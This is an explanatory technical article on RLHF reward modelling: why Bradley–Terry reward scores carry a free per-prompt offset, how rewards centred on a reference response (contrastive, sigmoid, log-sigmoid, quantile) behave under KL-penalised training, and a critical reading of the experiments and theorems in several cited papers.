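# Scoring language-model outputs against a reference response to the same prompt

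## Why a reward score needs a second response to be read

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). Researchers call a model described by these probabilities a policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which gives each response a numerical score. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them, and adjust the model to make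 high-scoring responses more likely.

A response with a reward score of 7 on one prompt may be no better than a response with a score of −1 on another, because of how developers train reward models. One remedy is to score each output against a second response to the same prompt, called the reference response.

### From choices to scores

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The fine-tuning data contain one good reply, with an apology, an explanation and a new date. The preference data also contain a worse reply, which advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,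 Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the SFT model writes both responses in each pair and a human labeller picks one. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer on top. The layer reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response and turns it into a single number, r(x, y). No labeller ever supplied such a number, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

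P(a labeller prefers y to y' on prompt x) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98; a difference of −2 gives 0.12.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking y is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in true scores. Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a labeller who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

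Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

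### The free constant on every prompt

Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt. The predicted comparison becomes

sigmoid([r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y') + c(x)]) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y')),

which is what it was before. This c(x) is the per-prompt offset. Since no predicted comparison changes, the training loss does not change either, and human choices cannot favour one offset over another, however many of them the developers collect.

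Longer rankings do not determine the offset either. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same result for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of any number of responses. The offset multiplies the numerator and denominator of every term by e^c(x), so it cancels. They call this a well-known under-specification of the whole family of models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the same proof for a different training objective.

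Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt the scores 7 and 5, and two responses to another prompt the scores −1 and −3. The difference is 2 on both prompts, so on both the model predicts that a labeller will choose the higher-scored response with probability 0.88. Subtracting 8 from both scores on the first prompt turns them into −1 and −3 without changing that prediction. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the original scores that the weaker response to the first prompt, at 5, is better than the stronger response to the second, at −1. Putting scores from different prompts into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the mistake worse. Comparing 7 with −1 gives a "win probability" of 0.9997, but after the subtraction the same two responses get 0.50.

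A milder form of this problem arises wherever statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) treats a single pool of items, each with a latent score, and notes that one constraint on the location of the scores is enough to identify them. It requires the scores to sum to zero. Preference data for language models consist of many small pools, one for each prompt. Labellers compare two answers about the late assignment, or two summaries of a news story, but never an answer with a summary, so each prompt needs its own constraint.

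Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the rewards so that their mean over the whole dataset was zero. This common step leaves the differences between prompts unchanged, so interpreting a score still requires a second response to the same prompt. In the example, the mean of 7, 5, −1 and −3 is 2. Subtracting it gives 5, 3, −3 and −5, and the gap between the prompts is still 8.

Because one network scores all prompts, a trained reward model's offsets are not arbitrary in the way that random draws are, and they may carry some information about the prompt. But the loss would be the same with any other offsets, so the training data give no reason to read them as quality. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that only differences between scores can be interpreted as (log-odds of) preferences.

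Zeng and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, but that the best-fitting one becomes unique once the reward of a single reference action is known. For a language model, that means choosing one response per prompt, y_ref, and setting its score to zero by subtracting r(x, y_ref) from every score on that prompt. The subtraction cancels the offset because both scores contain it.

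### What training does with the scores

In the third step of RLHF, developers look for a policy π that earns high scores without straying far from the model they started with. Call that frozen starting policy π₀. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π || π₀),

where the expectation runs over prompts x from a training set and responses y that π itself writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's own responses of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), here averaged over prompts as well. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ would rarely have produced. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it saw in training, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

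If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the best one has an exact formula:

π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimum, π_opt, multiplies each response's original probability by e raised to the score over β, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, we start with the objective for a fixed prompt, which is the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. Writing r(x, y) as β log exp(r(x, y)/β) and collecting the logarithms turns this into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

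A smaller β makes the optimal policy favour the higher-scoring response more strongly. If π₀ gives two responses equal probability and their scores are 7 and 5, the optimal policy with β = 1 favours the higher-scoring one by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. With β = 2 the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1, and with β = 0.5 they rise to about 55 to 1. Scores of −1 and −3 would give the same odds in each case, since Z(x) absorbs the offset.

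Nobody can sample from this optimum directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that a usable estimate of Z(x) would take roughly 10^40 random samples when the starting policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1. Developers therefore approach the optimum step by step with reinforcement learning, most often using proximal policy optimization (PPO).

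The formula holds if any other reward replaces r(x, y), as long as the KL penalty stays the same. The choice of how to transform the score therefore determines the target policy of training.

### Four rewards built from a comparison

Researchers have proposed several rewards that measure an output against other responses to the same prompt. The table gives four of them, with their values for two outputs that score 7 and 3. The reference response scores 5, and the quantile reward uses four samples from the starting policy that score 4, 5, 6 and 8.

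| Reward | Formula | Output scoring 7 | Output scoring 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centred | r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) | 2 | −2 |
| Sigmoid (win probability) | sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Log-sigmoid | log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) | −0.13 | −2.13 |
| Quantile | share of π₀'s responses y' with r(x, y') ≤ r(x, y) | 0.75 | 0 |

The centred reward can take any value, the sigmoid and quantile rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log-sigmoid reward is always negative. Adding 8 to all the scores on the prompt would not change any entry in the table.

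*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the centred reward with several references. Before training, it samples k responses to each prompt from the SFT model, and it then subtracts their mean score from the output's score. The four samples above have a mean score of 5.75, so the output scoring 7 has a centred reward of 1.25.

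Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train on the sigmoid reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer the output to the reference. With M references, they average the M probabilities, which gives 0.71 for the same four samples.

Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the win probability. Their formula needs only a reference value for each prompt. This can be the score of an actual response or an estimated statistic, such as a high percentile of the SFT model's scores.

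Matrenok and colleagues define the quantile reward over all the responses that the starting policy might write to the prompt, and estimate it from a finite sample. The estimate is similar to Fu's average, but it replaces each sigmoid with a step that is 1 when the output scores at least as high as the sampled response and 0 otherwise. The step depends on the sign of the margin but not its size, and it changes the average from 0.71 to the 0.75 in the table.

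### Two things called "reference"

The word "reference" is confusing in this literature because it can describe either a policy or a response. Rafailov and colleagues call the policy in the KL penalty the reference policy and write it as π_ref, while Lambert calls it the reference model. Fu and colleagues use the subscript "ref" both for that policy and for the response score they subtract. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by writing π₀ for the policy and y_ref for the response.

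A reference response is a text whose score enters the reward. The starting policy is a probability distribution over all texts, and its probabilities enter the KL penalty. The names are probably confused because the SFT model often both supplies the reference responses and serves as the model from which the penalty measures distance. However, the two can be chosen separately. When Wang and colleagues train a model to be harmless, the reference response is a stock refusal like "I can't answer that", while the KL penalty still refers to the SFT model. A developer could also keep the reference responses and measure the penalty from an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, an option Lambert mentions. In the table, only the quantile reward ties the two together by definition, because it scores responses against the starting policy's own output. Researchers who evaluate many models against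 one fixed opponent call the source of the reference responses the anchor.

Training maximises an average over prompts, and evaluators report average win rates, so a win probability of 0.88 counts the same on every prompt. Removing the offset makes it sensible to compute that average, but the same win probability may not mean the same thing on two prompts, because it also depends on the reference. An output scoring 7 has a win probability of 0.88 against a reference scoring 5, but the same output has a win probability of 0.27 against a reference scoring 8.

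## Whether subtracting the reference score changes anything by itself

Shen and colleagues argue that subtracting the reference score corrects for differences in how hard prompts are and how reliably the reward model scores responses to them. On a hard prompt the SFT model's own answers score low, so an output with a modest score still gets credit for beating them. They also argue that the subtraction reduces the influence on training of prompts where the reward model is unreliable. The opposing argument is that the subtraction takes the same amount off every response to a prompt, so it cannot change which responses training favours, or by how much.

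A simpler step is to constrain the scores to average zero, which *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) mentions as a way to lower variance. With one constant for the whole dataset, this step doesn't adjust for individual prompts.

### Contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues use the SFT model's mean score as the reference and call the resulting centred reward a "contrastive reward". They score the references in advance, so PPO is not delayed by generating extra text.

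They also changed the scale of the reward. The version of PPO they started from divides each reward by a running standard deviation of past rewards. They noticed that this standard deviation kept growing, which shrank the rewards, and that training went better without the division. Without it, however, subtracting a reference score makes the rewards smaller and acts much like a lower learning rate. To compensate, they multiply the centred reward by

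λ = (running mean of the raw score) / (running mean of the centred reward).

For the main experiments, they trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets: Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, and safety conversations from Peking University. They compared it with plain PPO, which trains on the raw scores. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. In a second set of results, called "human", three annotators voted only on the pairs GPT-4 had left tied, so these results keep GPT-4's verdict wherever it was consistent.

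| Task | Annotators and GPT-4: win / tie / loss (%) | GPT-4 alone: win / tie / loss (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 |
| Helpfulness | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| Summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 |
| PKU safety | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 |

Contrastive rewards won more often than they lost on every task, but some of the printed figures are unreliable. The annotators' row for summaries adds up to 103%, and a GPT-4 row for harmlessness against the SFT model adds up to 103.9%. The annotators' result for helpfulness in the main table differs from the 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 given elsewhere in the paper. It is identical to the row for summaries against direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so someone probably copied that row by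 mistake. The samples are also small, with about 100 prompts each for harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries. GPT-4's helpfulness judgments amount to roughly 21 wins and 11 losses, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

Shen and colleagues also scored the outputs with two public reward models not used in training, and the two gave very different margins. Against plain PPO, contrastive rewards won on 54.4% of the Anthropic prompts and 51.8% of the PKU prompts under UltraRM, but 77.2% and 76.3% under PairRM. On summaries, UltraRM's figure is 74.0% in one table and 80.0% in another. Under PairRM, contrastive rewards also beat plain PPO more often than they beat the SFT model on all three datasets, so plain PPO apparently did not improve on the SFT model by PairRM's scoring.

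In a separate run starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, 11.6% of attacks on a test of adversarial prompts succeeded with plain PPO, compared with 4.3% with contrastive rewards. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, the two methods scored almost the same, at 6.88 and 6.90.

The evidence about difficulty comes from Shen and colleagues, who split the prompts by the mean score of the SFT model's responses and measured how far PPO raised the score in each group. On all three datasets, contrastive rewards tended to bring larger gains on the low-scoring prompts. Shen and colleagues take a low mean as a sign that the SFT model answered badly, but training on comparisons does not determine a prompt's mean score. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding a suitable offset to each prompt's scores can change the share of the variation that lies between prompts to any value from 0 up to 1 without changing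 the training loss. If the reward model had been fitted to labellers' ratings of each response, the loss would have pulled each prompt's mean score towards its mean rating. With comparisons, the low-scoring group may contain hard prompts, prompts with low offsets, or both.

The gains are differences within a prompt, so the offset does not distort them. If they are real, training treated the two groups differently, which the opposing argument does not predict.

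### Why the subtraction should cancel

Let b(x) be the reference score for prompt x, or the mean score of several references. For any policy,

E[r(x, y) − b(x)] − β · KL = (E[r(x, y)] − β · KL) − E[b(x)].

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the same policy maximises the objective with or without the subtraction. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z(x) absorbs b(x) just as it absorbs the per-prompt offset.

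The subtraction also cancels during training, at least on average. PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. They sample a response and adjust the model's parameters to make that response more likely, in proportion to its reward. For one prompt, the average adjustment is E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)], where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Subtracting b(x) from the reward takes away

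E[b(x) ∇log π(y | x)] = b(x) Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The middle step holds because the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. The last step holds because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the derivative of their sum is zero. A constant reward pushes up the probability of every response, but the total cannot rise, so the pushes cancel. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different group, gives the same proof for any reward that was fixed before the model chose its next token.

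An amount subtracted from the reward in this way is called a baseline. According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a baseline cancels if it depends only on the prompt and on things that are independent of the sampled response given the prompt. References that the SFT model wrote before training meet this condition.

Suppose a model can write only two responses, which score 7 and 5. It has a single parameter θ and writes the first response with probability π(first) = sigmoid(θ). At θ = 0, the two responses are equally likely, and ∇log π is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Multiplying these by the raw scores gives adjustments to θ of 3.5 and −2.5, which average 0.5. If a reference score of 5 is subtracted first, the adjustments are 1 and 0, which also average 0.5.

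In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, the reference score cancels exactly on every update. GRPO samples G responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each one. If every reward already has b(x) taken off, the mean has b(x) taken off too:

[rᵢ − b(x)] − mean of [rⱼ − b(x)] = rᵢ − mean of rⱼ.

GRPO usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation as well. *VeriGate* (2026) proves that rewards normalised this way stay the same when every reward r for a prompt x is replaced by a(x)·r + b(x), as long as a(x) is positive. The proof concerns scores for individual reasoning steps, but the algebra is the same for whole responses. So under GRPO, a positive λ would cancel out along with the reference score.

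### The claim about unreliable reward models

Shen and colleagues support their claim about noise with a theorem for a simplified case in which every reward is 0 or 1. Let p be the share of the policy's outputs to a prompt that are truly good. Let c0 be the probability that the reward model gives a 1 to a bad response, and c1 the probability that it gives a 0 to a good one. According to the theorem, the expected centred reward is

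(1 − c0 − c1) · P(the output and the reference get different rewards) · (2p − 1).

They interpret the first factor as penalizing prompts where the reward model often errs, and the last as giving less weight to hard prompts, where p is small.

The first factor is present without any subtraction. Good outputs earn a 1 with probability 1 − c1 and bad ones with probability c0, so the expected raw reward is

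p(1 − c1) + (1 − p)c0 = c0 + (1 − c0 − c1)p.

If the SFT model's responses are truly good with probability q, their expected reward is c0 + (1 − c0 − c1)q. Subtracting this from the expected raw reward leaves (1 − c0 − c1)(p − q). The subtraction removes c0, which is only another per-prompt offset. Training responds to the slope in p, which is 1 − c0 − c1 in both cases, so errors weaken the training signal by the same amount. With c0 = 0.2 and c1 = 0.1, for example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the expected raw reward from 0.55 to 0.62 and, if q is 0.3, the expected centred reward from 0.14 to 0.21.

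The rest of the theorem is false in general. At the start of training the policy is the SFT model, so p equals q and the expected centred reward must be zero. But with p = 0.8 and both error rates at 0.1, the theorem's formula gives about 0.18. One step of the proof wrongly treats the output and the reference as equally likely to get matching rewards whether the output is good or bad. In this example the probability of a match is 0.69 for good outputs and 0.31 for bad ones. The formula therefore does not support the claim about difficulty either.

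### An experiment with subtraction alone

Wang and colleagues tested the subtraction separately from the log-sigmoid that they normally apply after it. They used PPO on the helpfulness task to train one set of models on raw scores and another on scores with only the reference score subtracted. The subtraction alone did not change performance. They explain this with the argument above, that the subtraction does not change the optimum.

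Their set-up suits the question better than Shen and colleagues' does. They trained for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence in all cases, and varied the strength of the KL penalty, so we can compare models that have moved equally far from the starting policy. Shen and colleagues used a single β of 0.05, kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, and report no KL distances, so their better results could come partly from a policy that moved further.

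Still, Wang and colleagues ran this test on only one task, with one small model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They also subtracted an estimate of the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores rather than the mean. Subtracting either value leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the two can affect training differently before it reaches that optimum.

### What the subtraction can change during training

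The reference score cancels from the gradient on average, but training estimates the gradient from samples, and subtracting the score changes how much those estimates vary. In the example with two responses, the raw scores produce adjustments of 3.5 and −2.5, which have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting a reference score of 5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and subtracting 6 reduces it to zero. Subtracting 13 raises it to 3.5, which is worse than using no reference.

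*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the policy's own expected reward on the prompt as the baseline that minimises this variance. The exact minimiser is a weighted average of rewards in which responses with larger gradients count for more, but in the example the weighted and unweighted averages are equal. The 85th percentile is a poor choice by this standard because, if scores follow a normal distribution, subtracting it leaves squared rewards about twice as large on average as subtracting the mean. Wang and colleagues' null result is therefore weaker evidence against a benefit from lower variance than it would have been if they had subtracted the mean.

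The best direct evidence for such a benefit comes from *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023). *ReMax* starts from REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by its raw reward. For every prompt, the current policy generates one response by random sampling and another greedily, by always taking the most probable next token. *ReMax* subtracts the greedy response's score from the sampled response's score and trains on the difference. The greedy response's score depends on the prompt and the policy but not on the random sample, so it meets the condition for cancelling on average.

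Li and colleagues compared ReMax with plain REINFORCE by training OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, on Anthropic's conversations. Plain REINFORCE had much larger gradients and reached a lower reward. Subtracting a reference score, as ReMax does, can make a large difference when training has no other baseline. They also report that ReMax matched or exceeded PPO while using about 46% less GPU memory on a 7-billion-parameter model.

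Unlike Shen and colleagues' reference, ReMax's also changes with the policy during training. If training raises the policy's average score on a prompt from 5 to 12, the greedy response's score should rise by roughly the same amount. A stored mean from the SFT model stays near 5, so subtracting it leaves an offset of about 7 points in every response's score, which doesn't help distinguish better responses from worse ones. Subtracting the stored mean therefore reduces variance less as the policy improves.

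PPO, however, already has a baseline. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far, and it credits each token with how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If the critic predicts well, subtracting a reference score removes little additional variance. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports a related experiment varying a PPO parameter that trades variance against bias. Reward was highest at the value with the most variance and no bias, and it fell steadily as the parameter moved away from that value. This makes it less likely that high variance held back plain PPO in Shen and colleagues' runs. It does not show that baselines are useless, because even the best-performing value was tested with a learned baseline.

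#### The critic has to learn the offset

Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the critic's training, since a critic can remove a prompt's offset only after learning to predict it. They prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward models whose scores differ only by a per-prompt offset, if the critic starts from the same initial values in both cases.

The reward model's score arrives at the last token, and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens, commonly multiplying it by a factor such as 0.95 at each step. With an untrained critic, an offset of 8 adds 8 to the last token's credit and about 4.8 to that of a token ten places earlier. This extra credit depends on how much text follows, so it does not cancel on average. At any point in the response, stopping gains about 3.2 more credit from the offset than continuing for ten tokens, which exceeds the 2-point gap between the responses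 scoring 7 and 5. Until the critic has learned the offset, a positive offset therefore encourages short responses and a negative one encourages long ones.

If the factor of 0.95 is PPO's discount on later rewards, the effect persists even with a perfect critic, because the objective itself discounts the offset less for shorter responses. Shen and colleagues list a discount of 0.95 among their settings, although 1 is more usual in RLHF. Subtracting the reference score removes the offset before it reaches the critic, which is a plausible reason why contrastive rewards would help.

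Wu and colleagues did not test the effect of the offset on its own. They built a different algorithm, P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and uses each as the reference for the other. Without clipping or reuse of old samples, its update is the average of

½ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] · ∇log[π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x)].

P3O's update uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so any offset they share cancels. On Anthropic's conversations, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues had doubled PPO's batch size so that both algorithms used the same number of responses. But P3O also has no critic, updates whole responses instead of single tokens, and limits the size of updates differently. The P3O model had also moved further from its starting policy, with a KL divergence of 9.8 compared with 7.0 for PPO. Any of these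 differences could explain the result.

#### Normalisation and clipping

Many PPO implementations divide rewards by a running standard deviation, so the offset matters even with a perfect critic. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 7 and 5, and two responses to another score −1 and −3. The standard deviation of all four scores is 4.1, mostly because of the gap between the prompts. Dividing by it shrinks the 2-point difference within each prompt to 0.49. If the division leaves the KL penalty unchanged and β = 1, the optimal policy then favours the better of two equally likely responses by only 1.6 to 1. Subtracting each prompt's mean first gives scores of 1 and −1 on both prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference stays at 2 after division and the odds are 7.4 to 1.

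Clipping can remove the difference between two responses' rewards. If an implementation caps rewards at 5, the responses scoring 7 and 5 receive the same reward. If it first subtracts a reference score of 5, they receive 2 and 0, and the cap has no effect. Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation of the score, such as a cap, is sensitive to the per-prompt offset.

PPO has another clipping rule that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Which limit applies depends on whether the token's credit is positive or negative. If an offset gives every response positive credit, the rule can stop updates from raising the probability of some responses but not others, so the offset's effects on different responses no longer cancel out.

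Wu and colleagues list reward normalisation, scaling and clipping among the known sources of instability in PPO. Shen and colleagues say that training improved when they dropped the running division, but they give no figures, and their paper has no other experimental evidence on this point. They do not report whether the plain PPO runs kept the division. If those runs did, part of the advantage of contrastive rewards comes from dropping it. They also report no runs that vary reward clipping with and without the subtraction.

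#### The rescaling by λ

The factor λ is the clearest reason to doubt that Shen and colleagues measured the effect of subtraction alone. They multiply the reward by λ but leave the KL coefficient β unchanged, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by λ. If the raw scores average 5 and the centred rewards average 2, λ is 2.5, and a β of 0.05 acts like a β of 0.02. This weaker effective penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point than plain PPO does with the same nominal β.

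λ also brings the offset back. Adding 8 to every score raises the mean of the raw scores from 5 to 13 and leaves the mean of the centred rewards at 2, so λ goes from 2.5 to 6.5. An arbitrary constant in the reward model thus sets how strongly training pushes against the KL penalty. Early in training, when the policy still resembles the SFT model, the centred rewards average close to zero and λ can become extremely large. If the two means have opposite signs, λ is negative, and training would favour the worse responses. Shen and colleagues describe no safeguard against either case.

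The ablations vary the number of references but never test λ and the subtraction separately. Running plain PPO at several values of β, and comparing models at equal KL divergence, would show how much of the gain comes from giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. Until someone does this in the same set-up, we can't rule out that λ accounts for some or all of the advantage over plain PPO.

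## The view that the reward should be the log-probability of beating a good reference

Subtracting a reference score doesn't change the optimal policy, so a developer who wants training to aim for a different policy also has to apply a nonlinear transformation to the score. The labellers' choices don't determine which transformation to use, because any increasing function of the score ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order. Wang and colleagues therefore first specify the policy they want, then derive the reward that makes KL-penalised training produce it.

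### From "good" to a log-sigmoid

The policy they want is the starting policy conditioned on its responses being good. Bayes' rule turns this into a formula:

π_target(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y) / P(good | x).

This policy multiplies each response's original probability by the chance that the response is good, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. One could sample from it by drawing responses from the starting policy and keeping each with probability P(good | x, y).

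Wang and colleagues then add an exponent that controls how strictly to select. The target becomes proportional to

π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is the policy above. With β = 0.5, a response has to pass two independent judgements of whether it is good, and with β = 0.1, it has to pass ten.

KL-penalised training with a reward u(x, y) has an optimum proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). The two expressions match if and only if u(x, y) is log P(good | x, y), plus any constant that is the same for every response to a prompt.

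Up to this point "good" could mean anything. Wang and colleagues now define a response as good if a labeller would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model that happens with probability sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), so the reward is

u(x, y) = log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

If two outputs score 7 and 5 and the reference scores 5, the outputs' win probabilities against it are 0.88 and 0.50. If the starting policy writes both equally often and β = 1, the log-sigmoid reward makes the better output 1.8 times as likely as the other, compared with 7.4 times for the raw score.

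### Why the score has to be centred first

The per-prompt offset cancels out of the raw objective, but not inside a log-sigmoid. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 7 and 5, another scores them −1 and −3, and a developer applies the log-sigmoid to these scores without subtracting anything first. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the first reward model leads to odds of 1.006 to 1 in favour of the better response, and the second to odds of 5.7 to 1. Training would barely change the response probabilities in the first case and would change them a good deal in the second, although the preferences are identical.

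This problem comes from training on comparisons. If labellers had marked individual responses as good or bad, the score r would estimate the log-odds of "good", and log sigmoid(r) would be the right reward without a reference.

Wang and colleagues tried the uncentred version on the helpfulness task, which is equivalent to giving every prompt a reference score of zero. It did worse than the raw reward, whereas centring alone had made no difference. They suggest that the cause may be the arbitrary offset, or that zero may be a bad place for the log-sigmoid to bend. If the bend is too low, the reward saturates while the responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and changes almost nothing.

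The ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it used only one constant. A run with a well-chosen constant for the whole dataset would have shown how much the prompt-by-prompt reference matters. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) come close to running it in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They also use Anthropic's conversations, but they transform the harmlessness score around one fixed threshold for all prompts, which they consider more principled and scalable than a reference that changes with the prompt. Above the threshold the reward grows logarithmically, and below it the penalty is twice as steep as in the original score.

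A search over a small set of values picked a threshold of zero. A larger model judged the resulting model more harmless in 75% of the comparisons that were not ties (55% of all comparisons were ties), and rated the two about equal on helpfulness. A fixed threshold can therefore work on some trained reward models, but a developer can't be sure it will work on the next one, whose offsets may differ.

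### What happens to responses that already win

The slope of the log-sigmoid equals the probability of losing. If an output has a 0.12 probability of beating the reference, a small increase in its score raises the reward by 0.88 times that increase, compared with only 0.12 times when the probability is 0.88. The reward is close to a straight line below the reference and flattens quickly towards its ceiling of zero above it. When one model has to improve on many prompts at once, this focuses training on the prompts where it still loses.

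Wang and colleagues illustrate the flattening with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, or odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the relative likelihood of the slightly better response by the ratio of these odds, about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. They argue that if the reference is good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

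Their experiments used much weaker penalties than β = 1. On helpfulness, β ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw reward and from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the log-sigmoid, which needs a weaker penalty to move the policy equally far. At these penalties, the optimal policy under the log-sigmoid multiplies the relative likelihood by between 1.07 and 1.6. Under the raw reward, the factor is at least 3,300 and reaches about 250 billion at the weakest penalty. The contrast in the example is therefore much larger at the penalties used in the experiments than at β = 1.

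The log-sigmoid also limits how much more likely any single response can become. With β = 1, a response can become at most 1/P(good | x) times as likely as it was under the starting policy, since P(good | x, y) is never above 1. If the starting policy beats the reference 20% of the time on some prompt, no response to that prompt can become more than five times as likely. A smaller β loosens this limit. The raw reward has no such limit, so one outlier with an enormous score can get most of the policy's probability.

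### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's two sets of comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For each task, they trained a reward model on half of the data and used the other half for reinforcement learning. They built the reward models from T5-base, an older Google language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, which they had first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. For harmlessness, the reference was the stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's scores. They trained with PPO at eight values of β for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, once with each reward.

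Two evaluators not used in training judged the results. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model. A helpfulness response counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the SFT model's responses to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the threshold was the 95th percentile. The other evaluator, a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, chose between the trained model's response and a random one from the SFT model. It compared each pair eight times in each order, and the majority choice won.

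The models trained on the log-sigmoid reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence from the starting policy, under both evaluators. Because the comparison is at equal KL divergence, a larger move from the starting policy can't explain the gain. A policy that fully optimised the raw reward would have the highest possible average score at its KL divergence, so a policy trained on the log-sigmoid reward can't beat it on average score. It has to win by spreading the scores differently, or by reaching scores that agree better with another evaluator's.

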